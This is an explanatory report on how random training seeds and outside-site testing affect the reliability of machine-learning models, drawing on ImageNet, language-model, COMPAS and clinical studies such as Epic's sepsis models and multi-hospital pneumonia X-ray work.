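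The same team then moved to a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Full pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so they reset the final layers to random values 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The result depended on the mixture:

- With 5% exam questions, most models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format.
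- With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and the other scored 25% or more, which is what guessing among four options would give.
- Above 20%, all 80 models scored at about the guessing level or better.

A developer who trained only once on the 10% mixture could have concluded either that it was enough to teach the answer format or that it wasn't. With the same mixture, all 80 versions of a model three times as large scored at about the guessing level or higher. The experiment only approximates repeating the full training, because most of each model's weights came from one pretraining run. The clusters mainly reflect whether a model learned the answer format.

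In both studies, larger models learned a given task more reliably, which is encouraging for simple tasks. Seeds may still matter in large models, though, because a large model might learn a harder task as unreliably as a small one learns repetition. Neither study tested this.

### How much of the variation is noise?

Jordan provides the strongest evidence against giving much weight to differences between seeds. He argues that in standard, well-tuned training, all seeds would perform almost equally well on unlimited data like the training data, and that those with higher scores happen to suit the particular test items.

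His argument depends on the assumption that mistakes on different items are independent across runs. For one pair of CIFAR-10 photographs, 36.2% of 60,000 models classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of models would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test images, the actual and expected percentages differed by more than two points for only five pairs.

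Jordan also found that the seed has no special role in producing variation. Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 made two long training runs disagree on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for entirely different seeds. Because training amplifies even tiny differences, fixing one source of randomness will not make such a pipeline produce the same model each time.

Jordan also found real differences between runs on shifted data, and not only on sketches of objects. He trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, 1,000 times on ImageNet. After correction for test noise, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.179 percentage points on ObjectNet and 0.181 on ImageNet-R, both shifted test sets, but only 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection meant to match the original. Accuracy on ObjectNet had almost no relation to accuracy on sketches, so there was no sign that any seed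 did better on all unfamiliar data. Jordan says the reason for the extra variation under shift is unknown.

These results conflict with the 2020 paper much less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. D'Amour and colleagues had also checked whether the differences between their models exceeded what randomly scattered errors would produce. For both ResNet-50 and BiT, the differences exceeded that level on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001) but not on standard ImageNet (p = 0.203 and p = 0.474). Both teams found little real variation on familiar images and more on unfamiliar ones.

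Correcting for noise would barely change the result for pixelated images. With a mean accuracy of 19.7% on 50,000 images, noise could contribute a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, and the observed standard deviation was 2.4 points. The correction would mainly reduce the spread on standard images. If ResNet-50's real spread on those images is close to the 0.034 points that Jordan estimated for ResNet-18, its spread on pixelated images is about 70 times as large, up from about 22 times before correction.

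Jordan's objection applies more strongly to small stress tests, such as the 109 photographs of type V skin, and to treating the best standard score as a sign of a better model. It also shows that a real difference can be too small to matter. A standard deviation of 0.2 points on ObjectNet would rarely affect a decision, but 17 points on sentences with swapped subjects and objects could.

Jordan and D'Amour and colleagues still disagree about which test matters. Jordan treats shifted data and unstable fine-tuning, which he saw in the large version of BERT, as exceptions to a general finding of stability. D'Amour and colleagues think shifted data should be expected when a model is in use. A hospital with a new camera has more reason to worry about instability on shifted data than to rely on Jordan's general finding.

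The general finding also depends on how the developer trains. When Jordan cut training from 64 passes through the data to four, the real standard deviation rose from 0.033 to 0.52 points. Doubling the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights) from its best value raised the real variance about fivefold, though the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points. The Pythia models were trained on only about one pass through their text, so Jordan's result for thoroughly trained image classifiers may not hold for language models.

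Models with equal average scores still give different answers on some images. Pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16.0% of standard ImageNet images. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 50.9% of images, compared with 24.5% of standard images of the same kinds of objects.

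## What does spread across runs say about the one model that ships?

The experiments so far compared many models from one pipeline, but users get only one of them. The shipped model's weights are fixed, and testers can examine it directly. If it correctly grades photographs from a clinic's new camera, why should the clinic care that a different seed would have produced a model that fails?

Sellam and colleagues distinguish a model artifact, meaning one set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it. A large test of the artifact is better evidence about how it behaves on the cases the test covers than any number of other runs. Spread across runs becomes useful when the question is about untested cases or other models.

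### Cases outside the test

When repeated training runs score very differently on a stress test, a shipped model that scored well did so partly by luck. Its developers therefore have less reason to expect it to do well on untested cases of the same kind.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* gives a mathematical example using a simplified neural network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights throughout training. When the network and dataset are very large, networks with different random weights have nearly the same error on data like the training data. But for any one of them, some small change, applied equally to every input, roughly triples its error and barely affects a network with different random weights. Each model therefore has a weakness that tests of the other runs would miss. The researchers chose the change to increase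 the error as much as possible, so ordinary changes in the data may increase it much less.

A developer who keeps the unshipped models can also use their disagreements to find individual cases that the shipped model may well have got wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer. The regularity that Jordan used to predict test noise implies that, on familiar data, an answer nearly all runs give is usually right, while one that barely half give is often wrong. This method works less well on unfamiliar data, where the regularity may not hold, and it can't find mistakes that all the runs make.

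### The next model and the training method

Developers retrain a shipped model when they get new data or want to fix a fault, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit plans for such changes in advance. The spread across runs gives some idea of how different the retrained model might be from the current one, which a test of the current model alone can't show.

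*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba language model, to refuse certain requests. At matching points in training, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 0.023. On a test of excessive refusals, the largest difference was 0.080. Retraining with a new seed could leave the model about as safe but make it refuse noticeably more harmless questions. Two seeds are too few to show how far a third might differ.

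A claim that one training method is safer than another is also a claim about pipelines. Sellam and colleagues give the example of a model whose gender-bias score falls from 0.35 to 0.25 after extra training meant to reduce it. A new model given the same treatment from the start of training scores 0.30. With only one model of each kind, nobody can tell whether treating from the start works less well or the new model had an unlucky random seed. In their actual experiment, the scores of treated and untreated models overlapped, so a researcher who compared one untreated model with one unrelated treated model could have concluded that the treatment increased bias.

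Researchers can also exploit the spread. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes "seed hacking", or reporting only the few seeds that make a new method look better than an old one. Suppose the two methods are equally good and a statistical test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the new one is better. A researcher who tries ten independent sets of seeds has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" improvement.

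### Reading the average and the spread together

Whether a spread is high depends on the standard a model has to meet. The invented pipeline has a mean accuracy of 0.80 and a real standard deviation of 0.027. If a clinic needs 0.75, about one run in 30 will fall short, but if it needs 0.78, nearly one in four will. The table shows what each combination of spread and average performance on a shifted test set implies.

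| | Good average | Poor average |
|---|---|---|
| Low spread | The pipeline reliably produces models that cope with this shift, and the next retraining will probably do so too. Other shifts still need testing. | The runs share a fault. A new seed won't fix it, so developers need to change the data or the training objective. |
| High spread | Many runs cope, but some may not. Developers need to test the shipped model itself and every later version. | Most runs do badly, but the pipeline may be able to produce a good model. Developers can add requirements that rule out the bad ones, or choose a good run and test it again. |

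A structural failure, such as the reliance on ink marks, affects every run alike, so low spread is not evidence of safety. Scores near zero also have little room to vary, so a pipeline that always fails will look very consistent.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports how harmful language models' answers were after fine-tuning on the same data with five different seeds. The scores varied moderately across seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82, partly because its answers were sampled at random. But fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful than the original in every case, so a developer who picked the fine-tuning recipe with the narrowest spread would still have ended up with a less safe model.

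### Choosing the best of several runs

Training several runs and shipping the best one may not give users a better model, because even real differences between runs may not carry over to the setting where people will use it.

D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so developers usually keep one from each cluster, and it hardly matters which one as long as the patients resemble those in the training data. The models used different choices of variants, and their error varied little for British participants but much more for others. Across the models, the correlation between the two errors was only 0.135. The standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British participants and no better on the rest.

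A developer who wants a model for a different population therefore has to choose it using data from that population, then test it on data not used to choose it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) follows this procedure for fairness. It searches up to 100 similar models for the one with the smallest disparity between groups on one set of data, then scores that model on a separate test set.

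In differentially private training, choosing the seed is itself a risk. This kind of training adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data, and the seed determines the noise. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* points out that choosing the seed by a rule an attacker could copy breaks the privacy guarantee.

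### What a new seed leaves unchanged

Seeds account for only some of the arbitrary choices behind a model. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) also lists the input features, the cases in the training set and the type of model. Settings such as the learning rate matter too, as does the choice of people who label the data. A different panel of doctors would grade some borderline eye photographs differently, and training with a hundred seeds on the first panel's grades would not show how much those differences would change the model.

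Researchers call the wider range of possible models the "Rashomon set", after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as all the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best, so it closely resembles the set F* in the definition of underspecification.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of how much such models conflict. Both start from a baseline model, normally the one that would ship. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competing model replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model.

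Their small example has 100 people, described by two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. The people with exactly one "yes" are the positive cases. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four classifiers tie for best, and each gets a different group wrong. Any two give different predictions for 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Every person's prediction depends on which of the four is used, so ambiguity is 100%.

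Accuracy limits discrepancy. Two models that give yes-or-no answers disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the baseline's error rate is R and the tolerance is ε, discrepancy is at most 2R + ε.

Marx and colleagues applied the measures to 5,380 records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of its training records. Among linear models at most one percentage point less accurate, one gave different predictions for 17% of records (the discrepancy), and ambiguity was 44%. The researchers then tried a simpler search, training 1,100 models that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. These models gave a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. Varying only the penalty therefore missed most of the conflicting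 predictions, and retraining with a handful of random seeds could miss them too.

The exact search has the opposite weakness, because it looks for models that disagree, including ones nobody is likely to train. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that it is often trivial to make a nearly identical model that changes the prediction for one individual. The 44% is therefore a worst case for linear models on those records, and ordinary retraining might affect far fewer people.

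### When a person's outcome depends on the seed

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant whom an equally accurate model from another run would have accepted. Black and colleagues argue that the bank can't justify the rejection by citing its model's accuracy. Such conflicts can also affect one group more than another. On a COMPAS dataset about violent crime, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

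Kim, a legal scholar whose work Black and colleagues discuss, argues that nobody is entitled to a particular model when others are equally accurate, so a developer may choose the one that disadvantages a protected group least. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) goes further, arguing that developers should have to look for such a model. The search can be simple. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that on many datasets, retrained models varied much more in their disparities between groups than in accuracy. Kim's argument gives developers a good reason to choose a fairer model, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant any reason for the choice between two equally fair ones.

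Creel and Hellman think arbitrary decisions are a problem only when they shut a person out everywhere, as they would if every lender used the same model. If lenders use different models, an applicant rejected by one can try another. Black and colleagues reply that US credit laws seem to guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not other lenders exist. But those laws offer limited support for this reply, because lenders must explain each rejection but have to justify how they make decisions only when their method disadvantages a protected group.

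Black and colleagues recommend that developers write down what a model must do besides being accurate, keep only the models that qualify, and then decide openly how to use them. They suggest that a government agency take a majority vote among the models, and that lenders each draw one at random so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere. They distinguish a deliberate random draw from a choice made without noticing, but in both cases the applicant's loan depends on a random seed.

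A majority vote among several runs makes a decision depend less on any single run, except in close cases. If 70% of possible runs would accept an applicant, a vote among 25 random runs will accept them about 98% of the time. If 52% would, the vote will accept them only about 58% of the time. Adding selection criteria may not narrow the choice to a single model either. When Marx and colleagues looked for the smallest accuracy gap between African-Americans and others in the COMPAS data, 102 competing models were still within 1% of the best on that criterion.

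Marx and colleagues argue that developers should report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error. Deployers could then consider giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable one, or not deploying the model. The case for such steps is strongest when a score decides the outcome automatically. When an official makes the final decision, a different seed might change the score without changing the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research had generally not tested whether such changes in the score affect the final decision.

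## What does testing at an outside site add?

Testing at an outside site can expose a fault that every training run shares, such as the melanoma models' reliance on ink marks. Repeated training misses such a fault because the runs don't differ in it.

### Later patients, other places, other equipment

A random held-out test set has the same mix of scanners, doctors and patients as the training data, so it can't show how the model performs when that mix changes. External validation tests the model on data where some part of the mix is different.

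The mildest form of outside testing uses patients diagnosed after developers built the model. *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* reports such a test of a model that detects cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of protein in the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The developers tested it on 440 of these later patients and 6,600 people of similar age and sex. The AUC was 0.84, down from 0.91 in the original study. Among Hispanic patients it was only 0.66, which hardly affected the overall AUC because 91% of the patients were white.

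A model's performance can also drop on new data from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a model for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on the original test set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, even though the two collection periods overlapped.

Testing at an outside site exposes a model to different staff, referral habits and record-keeping. *Application of symmetry evaluation to deep learning algorithm in detection of mastoiditis* reports tests of a model that finds infection in the bone behind the ear. The model's AUC was 0.861 on later patients and 0.845 on patients from elsewhere, a difference well within the margin of error.

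A test on other equipment, like the one with the new retinal camera, shows whether a model depends on how a particular machine records images. A test on another population shows whether the model still works when patients' ages differ or the disease is milder or rarer.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones, measured with the AUC (also called the C-statistic). At a new site, a model can maintain its discrimination but lose its calibration, meaning that its risk estimates no longer match how often patients have the disease. The simplest cause is a change in how common the disease is.

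Suppose a model learns to estimate risk where 20% of patients have a disease, then goes to a clinic where only 5% do. Sick patients look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones. A given scan should then multiply the odds of disease by the same factor in both places, but the starting odds differ. If π₀ is the share of patients with the disease where the model was developed and π₁ is the share at the new clinic,

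correct odds = model's odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

Here the correction factor is 0.053/0.25, or 0.21. A patient to whom the model gives a 50% risk has a true risk of about 17%. The correction shrinks every patient's odds by the same factor, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but every uncorrected estimate is too high.

A model can also predict too few cases at an outside site. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes two versions of a model for adults in primary care. At a Dutch teaching hospital, where 163 of 440 patients had sepsis, their C-statistics were 0.80 and 0.84. But they predicted only about 110 to 116 cases, so the actual number was 1.4 to 1.5 times as high.

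A fixed decision threshold can fail too. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* reports how a Mayo Clinic model that detects weak pumping of the heart performed on 4,277 adults in two Russian cities. The AUC was a respectable 0.82, but at the threshold from the original study, the model flagged only 26.9% of the people who had the condition (its sensitivity).

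The condition affected 7.8% of the original patients but only 0.6% of the Russian group, or about 26 people. The model flagged seven of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, at roughly 12% to 48%. A likely explanation for the misses is that cases found in the general population are milder than those in a hospital's records. Rarity alone can't explain them, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the condition.

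### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUC of each model on each test set.

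| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two models trained at a single hospital system each did significantly worse at the other system. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The confidence intervals for Indiana extend about 0.08 on either side of the AUC, so the test could easily have missed a real drop of 0.05.

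The score of 0.931 is misleading, because the same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images when they were tested separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from NIH. When a score has only two values, the AUC is the average of two such shares.

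Most of the apparent drop in Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815, therefore came from an inflated starting figure. The model ranked patients within Indiana about as well as within either hospital system it had trained on.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that staff place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also indicated the hospital. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai images came from the emergency department or the wards, with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with their colours inverted.

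To test whether differences in disease rates caused the inflated scores, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients. Pneumonia affected 5% of each group, but the groups differed in how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on data from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on data from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the shortcut inflates internal scores. The evidence that it harms performance elsewhere is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the two Indiana figures overlap.

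Calibration was far worse than one would expect from the AUCs. On a plot of observed frequency against estimated risk, a well-calibrated model gives a line with a slope of 1. The slopes in this study ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH images to 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai images.

### How to run the test

1. Freeze the model, including its weights, the way it prepares images and its decision threshold. Zech and colleagues reset the threshold for each test set so that the model would catch 95% of cases. Their study therefore can't show how many cases a fixed threshold would miss, which is what the Russian ECG test revealed.
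2. Keep the test data from the developers. Someone at the outside site should hold the correct answers, run the model and check that no patient was also in the training data. Public datasets are weaker for this purpose because developers may already have used them. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of imaging studies, 60 of 169 external validations used public data.
3. Fix the success criteria in advance. These include the definition of the disease, the lowest acceptable sensitivity and AUC, the tolerance for calibration errors and the rules for excluding patients. The pneumonia study had no such plan, so its results are better suited to raising concerns than to passing or failing a product.
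4. Collect enough cases. If a model's true sensitivity is 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 people with the disease. The total number of patients matters much less.
5. Report each site separately, with the number of cases and a confidence interval. A pooled score can hide a bad site, and it can also be higher than the score at any single site, as the 0.931 was.

If the developers adjust the model using data from the outside hospital, that hospital no longer counts as an outside site, and they need to test the adjusted model on other data.

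### The Epic sepsis models

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and flagged 18% of all stays. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not already received timely antibiotics, so it added little to what doctors were already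 doing.

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was labelled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more cases of sepsis, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC.

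Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores the model produced during routine care.

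| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. On the same visits, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A good AUC is not enough to deploy a model, because the threshold needed to catch a given share of cases can differ between sites. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but catching the same share at Michigan required a threshold of 14.

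Each of the four health systems had fine-tuned the model on data from its own past patients, so the study compares four local versions and can't show how an unadapted model would perform. The researchers also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, that excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

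Another problem is that the alerts were live during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. The alerts could therefore have produced some of the cases that the model seemed to predict. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so the effect was probably not large.

### How large is the usual drop?

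*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms. Of these algorithms, 70 (81%) performed worse on external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21. If outside sites made no difference, about half of the scores would fall by chance, so a drop in 81% of them suggests a real effect. Still, about half of the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing.

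The imaging review with the 169 external validations had similar results. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, external performance was on average 6% lower than internal performance. The results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less.

Neither average reliably predicts how a new product will perform. Both reviews could include only models with published external tests, and developers have little incentive to publish a failure. Yu and colleagues found no feature of a study that was associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital can't use their review to predict which models will perform much worse at a new site. They also advise caution when external scores are higher than internal ones. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes one such case from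 the review, in which the external set was a public collection of breast ultrasounds that contained very straightforward examples.

### Models that held up

Doctors track polycystic kidney disease, which fills the kidneys with cysts, by measuring kidney volume. This requires tracing the outline of each kidney on many images. *Deep Learning Automation of Kidney, Liver, and Spleen Segmentation* describes a model that draws the outlines on MRI scans. On 30 external patients, its average volume error was 3% for the left kidney and 7% for the right, about the same as the 5% and 6% in a separate prospective test on 30 new patients. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and a radiologist's and is 1 for an exact match, was 0.98 and 0.96.

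Thirty patients is a small sample, but the result is consistent with other work. *Are Image-Based Deep Learning Algorithms of Kidney Volume in Polycystic Kidney Disease* combined 19 studies with 5,622 patients and found an average Dice score of 0.953, although performance differed between types of scan.

These models may still perform well at outside sites because of the task they do. The edge of a kidney is visible in the image, and radiologists in different hospitals will draw it in nearly the same place. Whether a chest X-ray counts as showing pneumonia depends more on local habits. A model that looks for pneumonia can also improve its score by guessing how common the disease is at each hospital, which doesn't help a model trace an outline.

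Diagnostic models can also perform well at outside sites. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* cites a model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The model's AUC was 0.96 at development and 0.922 in patients from Bern, Oxford and Seoul.

Results at outside sites can vary widely among models for the same disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital. Performance fell for two models that used speech or handwriting, which depend on language in a way that brain scans do not. The speech model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on other groups of speakers, and the handwriting model's accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on a language it had not trained on.

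### Finding the cause of a drop

A lower score at an outside site doesn't prove that a pipeline is underspecified, because the score can fall even when the model's risk estimates are still correct. For example, suppose half the patients at one hospital have a 10% risk of a disease and the other half have a 90% risk, and a model estimates both correctly. Its AUC is 0.90. At a second hospital, half the patients have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk, and the model again estimates both correctly. Its AUC is now 0.60, because the patients' risks are closer together.

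Something similar may explain the results for Epic's second model. Its AUC was lowest at the two specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon, where more of the sepsis began after admission in patients with complicated illnesses. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that earlier research had also found such cases harder to predict.

Differences in labelling can also lower a score. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems used. A model that matched one standard perfectly would appear to make mistakes when scored against the other. A structural fault, such as the reliance on ink, is another possible cause.

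Repeated runs help separate these causes from underspecification. Suppose a developer trains ten models that all have a held-out AUC of about 0.90 and tests each at the outside site. If all ten score close to 0.80 there, the seed did not cause the drop. The developer can then ask one panel of doctors to relabel a sample of cases from both hospitals, or compare the scores on patients of similar age and severity. If the drop remains, a structural fault becomes more likely.

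If the ten models instead score from 0.70 to 0.89, and the test set is large enough to rule out noise, then the pipeline is underspecified for that site. Both problems can occur together, with a lower average and a wider spread. The answer can also differ between two outputs of the same software, as it did in the brain tumour study by Kaşkaya and Şen.

A hospital can test a model it has bought but normally can't retrain it. To learn whether a poor result came from an unlucky seed, the hospital needs the developer to train more models with different seeds and make them available for the same test.

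## Is one outside site enough?

A hospital deciding whether to buy a model may find only one published test at an outside site. An AUC of 0.85 in that test is good evidence of how well the model worked at the hospital that ran it, with the patients and equipment it had at the time, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work at any other hospital. One site can't show how much performance varies between sites, just as one training run can't show how much it varies between runs.

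### Why no model is simply "validated"

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues against calling any model validated, because patients and measurements differ from place to place and both change over time. In one study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

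Another of their examples, a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays, had an AUC of 0.78 on a random held-out test. The AUC dropped to 0.67 when researchers compared patients who were alike in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. When they also matched the scanner, the priority of the order and other details of how the hospital handled each patient, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently relied on clues that might not be present at another hospital.

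EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the death rate in British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011. It initially predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

Some journals require an external validation in every paper that presents a new model. Van Calster and colleagues question this rule, partly because it may encourage researchers to report the one site where their model did well.

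Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, question whether a model has to work everywhere. They imagine a large hospital whose model identifies patients likely to catch a contagious gut infection. The model helps staff prevent outbreaks there but performs badly at a rural partner hospital, because the large hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use and the rural one doesn't. The large hospital has no reason to stop using it. In their view, the demand for universal models often produces systems that are mediocre everywhere, because local habits carry useful information. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a more recent work on intensive care, gives this some support, finding that simple models trained on local data often outperformed complex ones trained elsewhere.

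This is a good argument for letting a hospital use a model that works only there, but it doesn't help a company that wants to sell one model to hundreds of hospitals. Futoma and colleagues accept that only data from several centres can show whether a model works at a new one.

### Testing at every hospital instead

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it. The hospital would first test the model on past records, then run it in silent mode, in which it makes predictions about current patients but the staff don't act on them. The developers would fine-tune the model on the data from this period, and the hospital would repeat the tests for as long as it used the model.

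Youssef and colleagues point out that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, regardless of which patients the model is meant for. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a particular hospital works. If a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, Youssef and colleagues would want to know how that was possible.

Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before use, so the disagreement is about whether tests elsewhere are still needed. Tests elsewhere are needed because a hospital must have some reason to install a model in the first place. Silent mode keeps untested predictions away from patients, but it takes time and staff, and no hospital can do it for every product on the market. Michigan's poor result for Epic's first sepsis model saved other hospitals from having to discover the problem themselves. *From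 bedside to bench* considers external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, though it agrees that no tool is ever fully validated.

The cost of local testing is another difficulty. According to ONC (2025), the US government's health IT office, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that among hospitals using machine learning that year, 70.7% checked the accuracy of all or most of their models and 58.1% monitored them after introduction. These figures are self-reported and don't show how good the checks were. A University of Minnesota research brief adds that hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to evaluate their models, while poorer ones bought off-the-shelf products. If local testing replaced outside testing, hospitals with little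 money or expertise would have the least evidence about how well their models work.

Small hospitals may also have too few patients to validate a model. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer group. A hospital that admits 2,000 patients a year, 2% of whom develop sepsis, sees 40 cases a year and would need two and a half to five years to reach that number. By then its patients or equipment may have changed. With 40 cases, the hospital could detect that a model predicts twice as many cases as occur, but not that it predicts a fifth too many. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* describes a hospital network in which two smaller sites had too few patients to meet the guidelines for adapting a model. The main site's model ranked patients at the smaller sites almost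 as well, but its calibration was moderately worse.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the testing to the intended use, which is the sensible compromise. A model that one hospital builds for itself needs a test on later patients and a period in silent mode. A model that will be used elsewhere also needs tests at other institutions.

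### Summarising several sites

Suppose five outside hospitals test the same model and get AUCs of 0.86, 0.83, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69. The average, 0.80, looks respectable, but the model performs much worse for patients at the last hospital. It is also possible to read too much into the lowest score, because the lowest among many small sites is probably low partly by chance.

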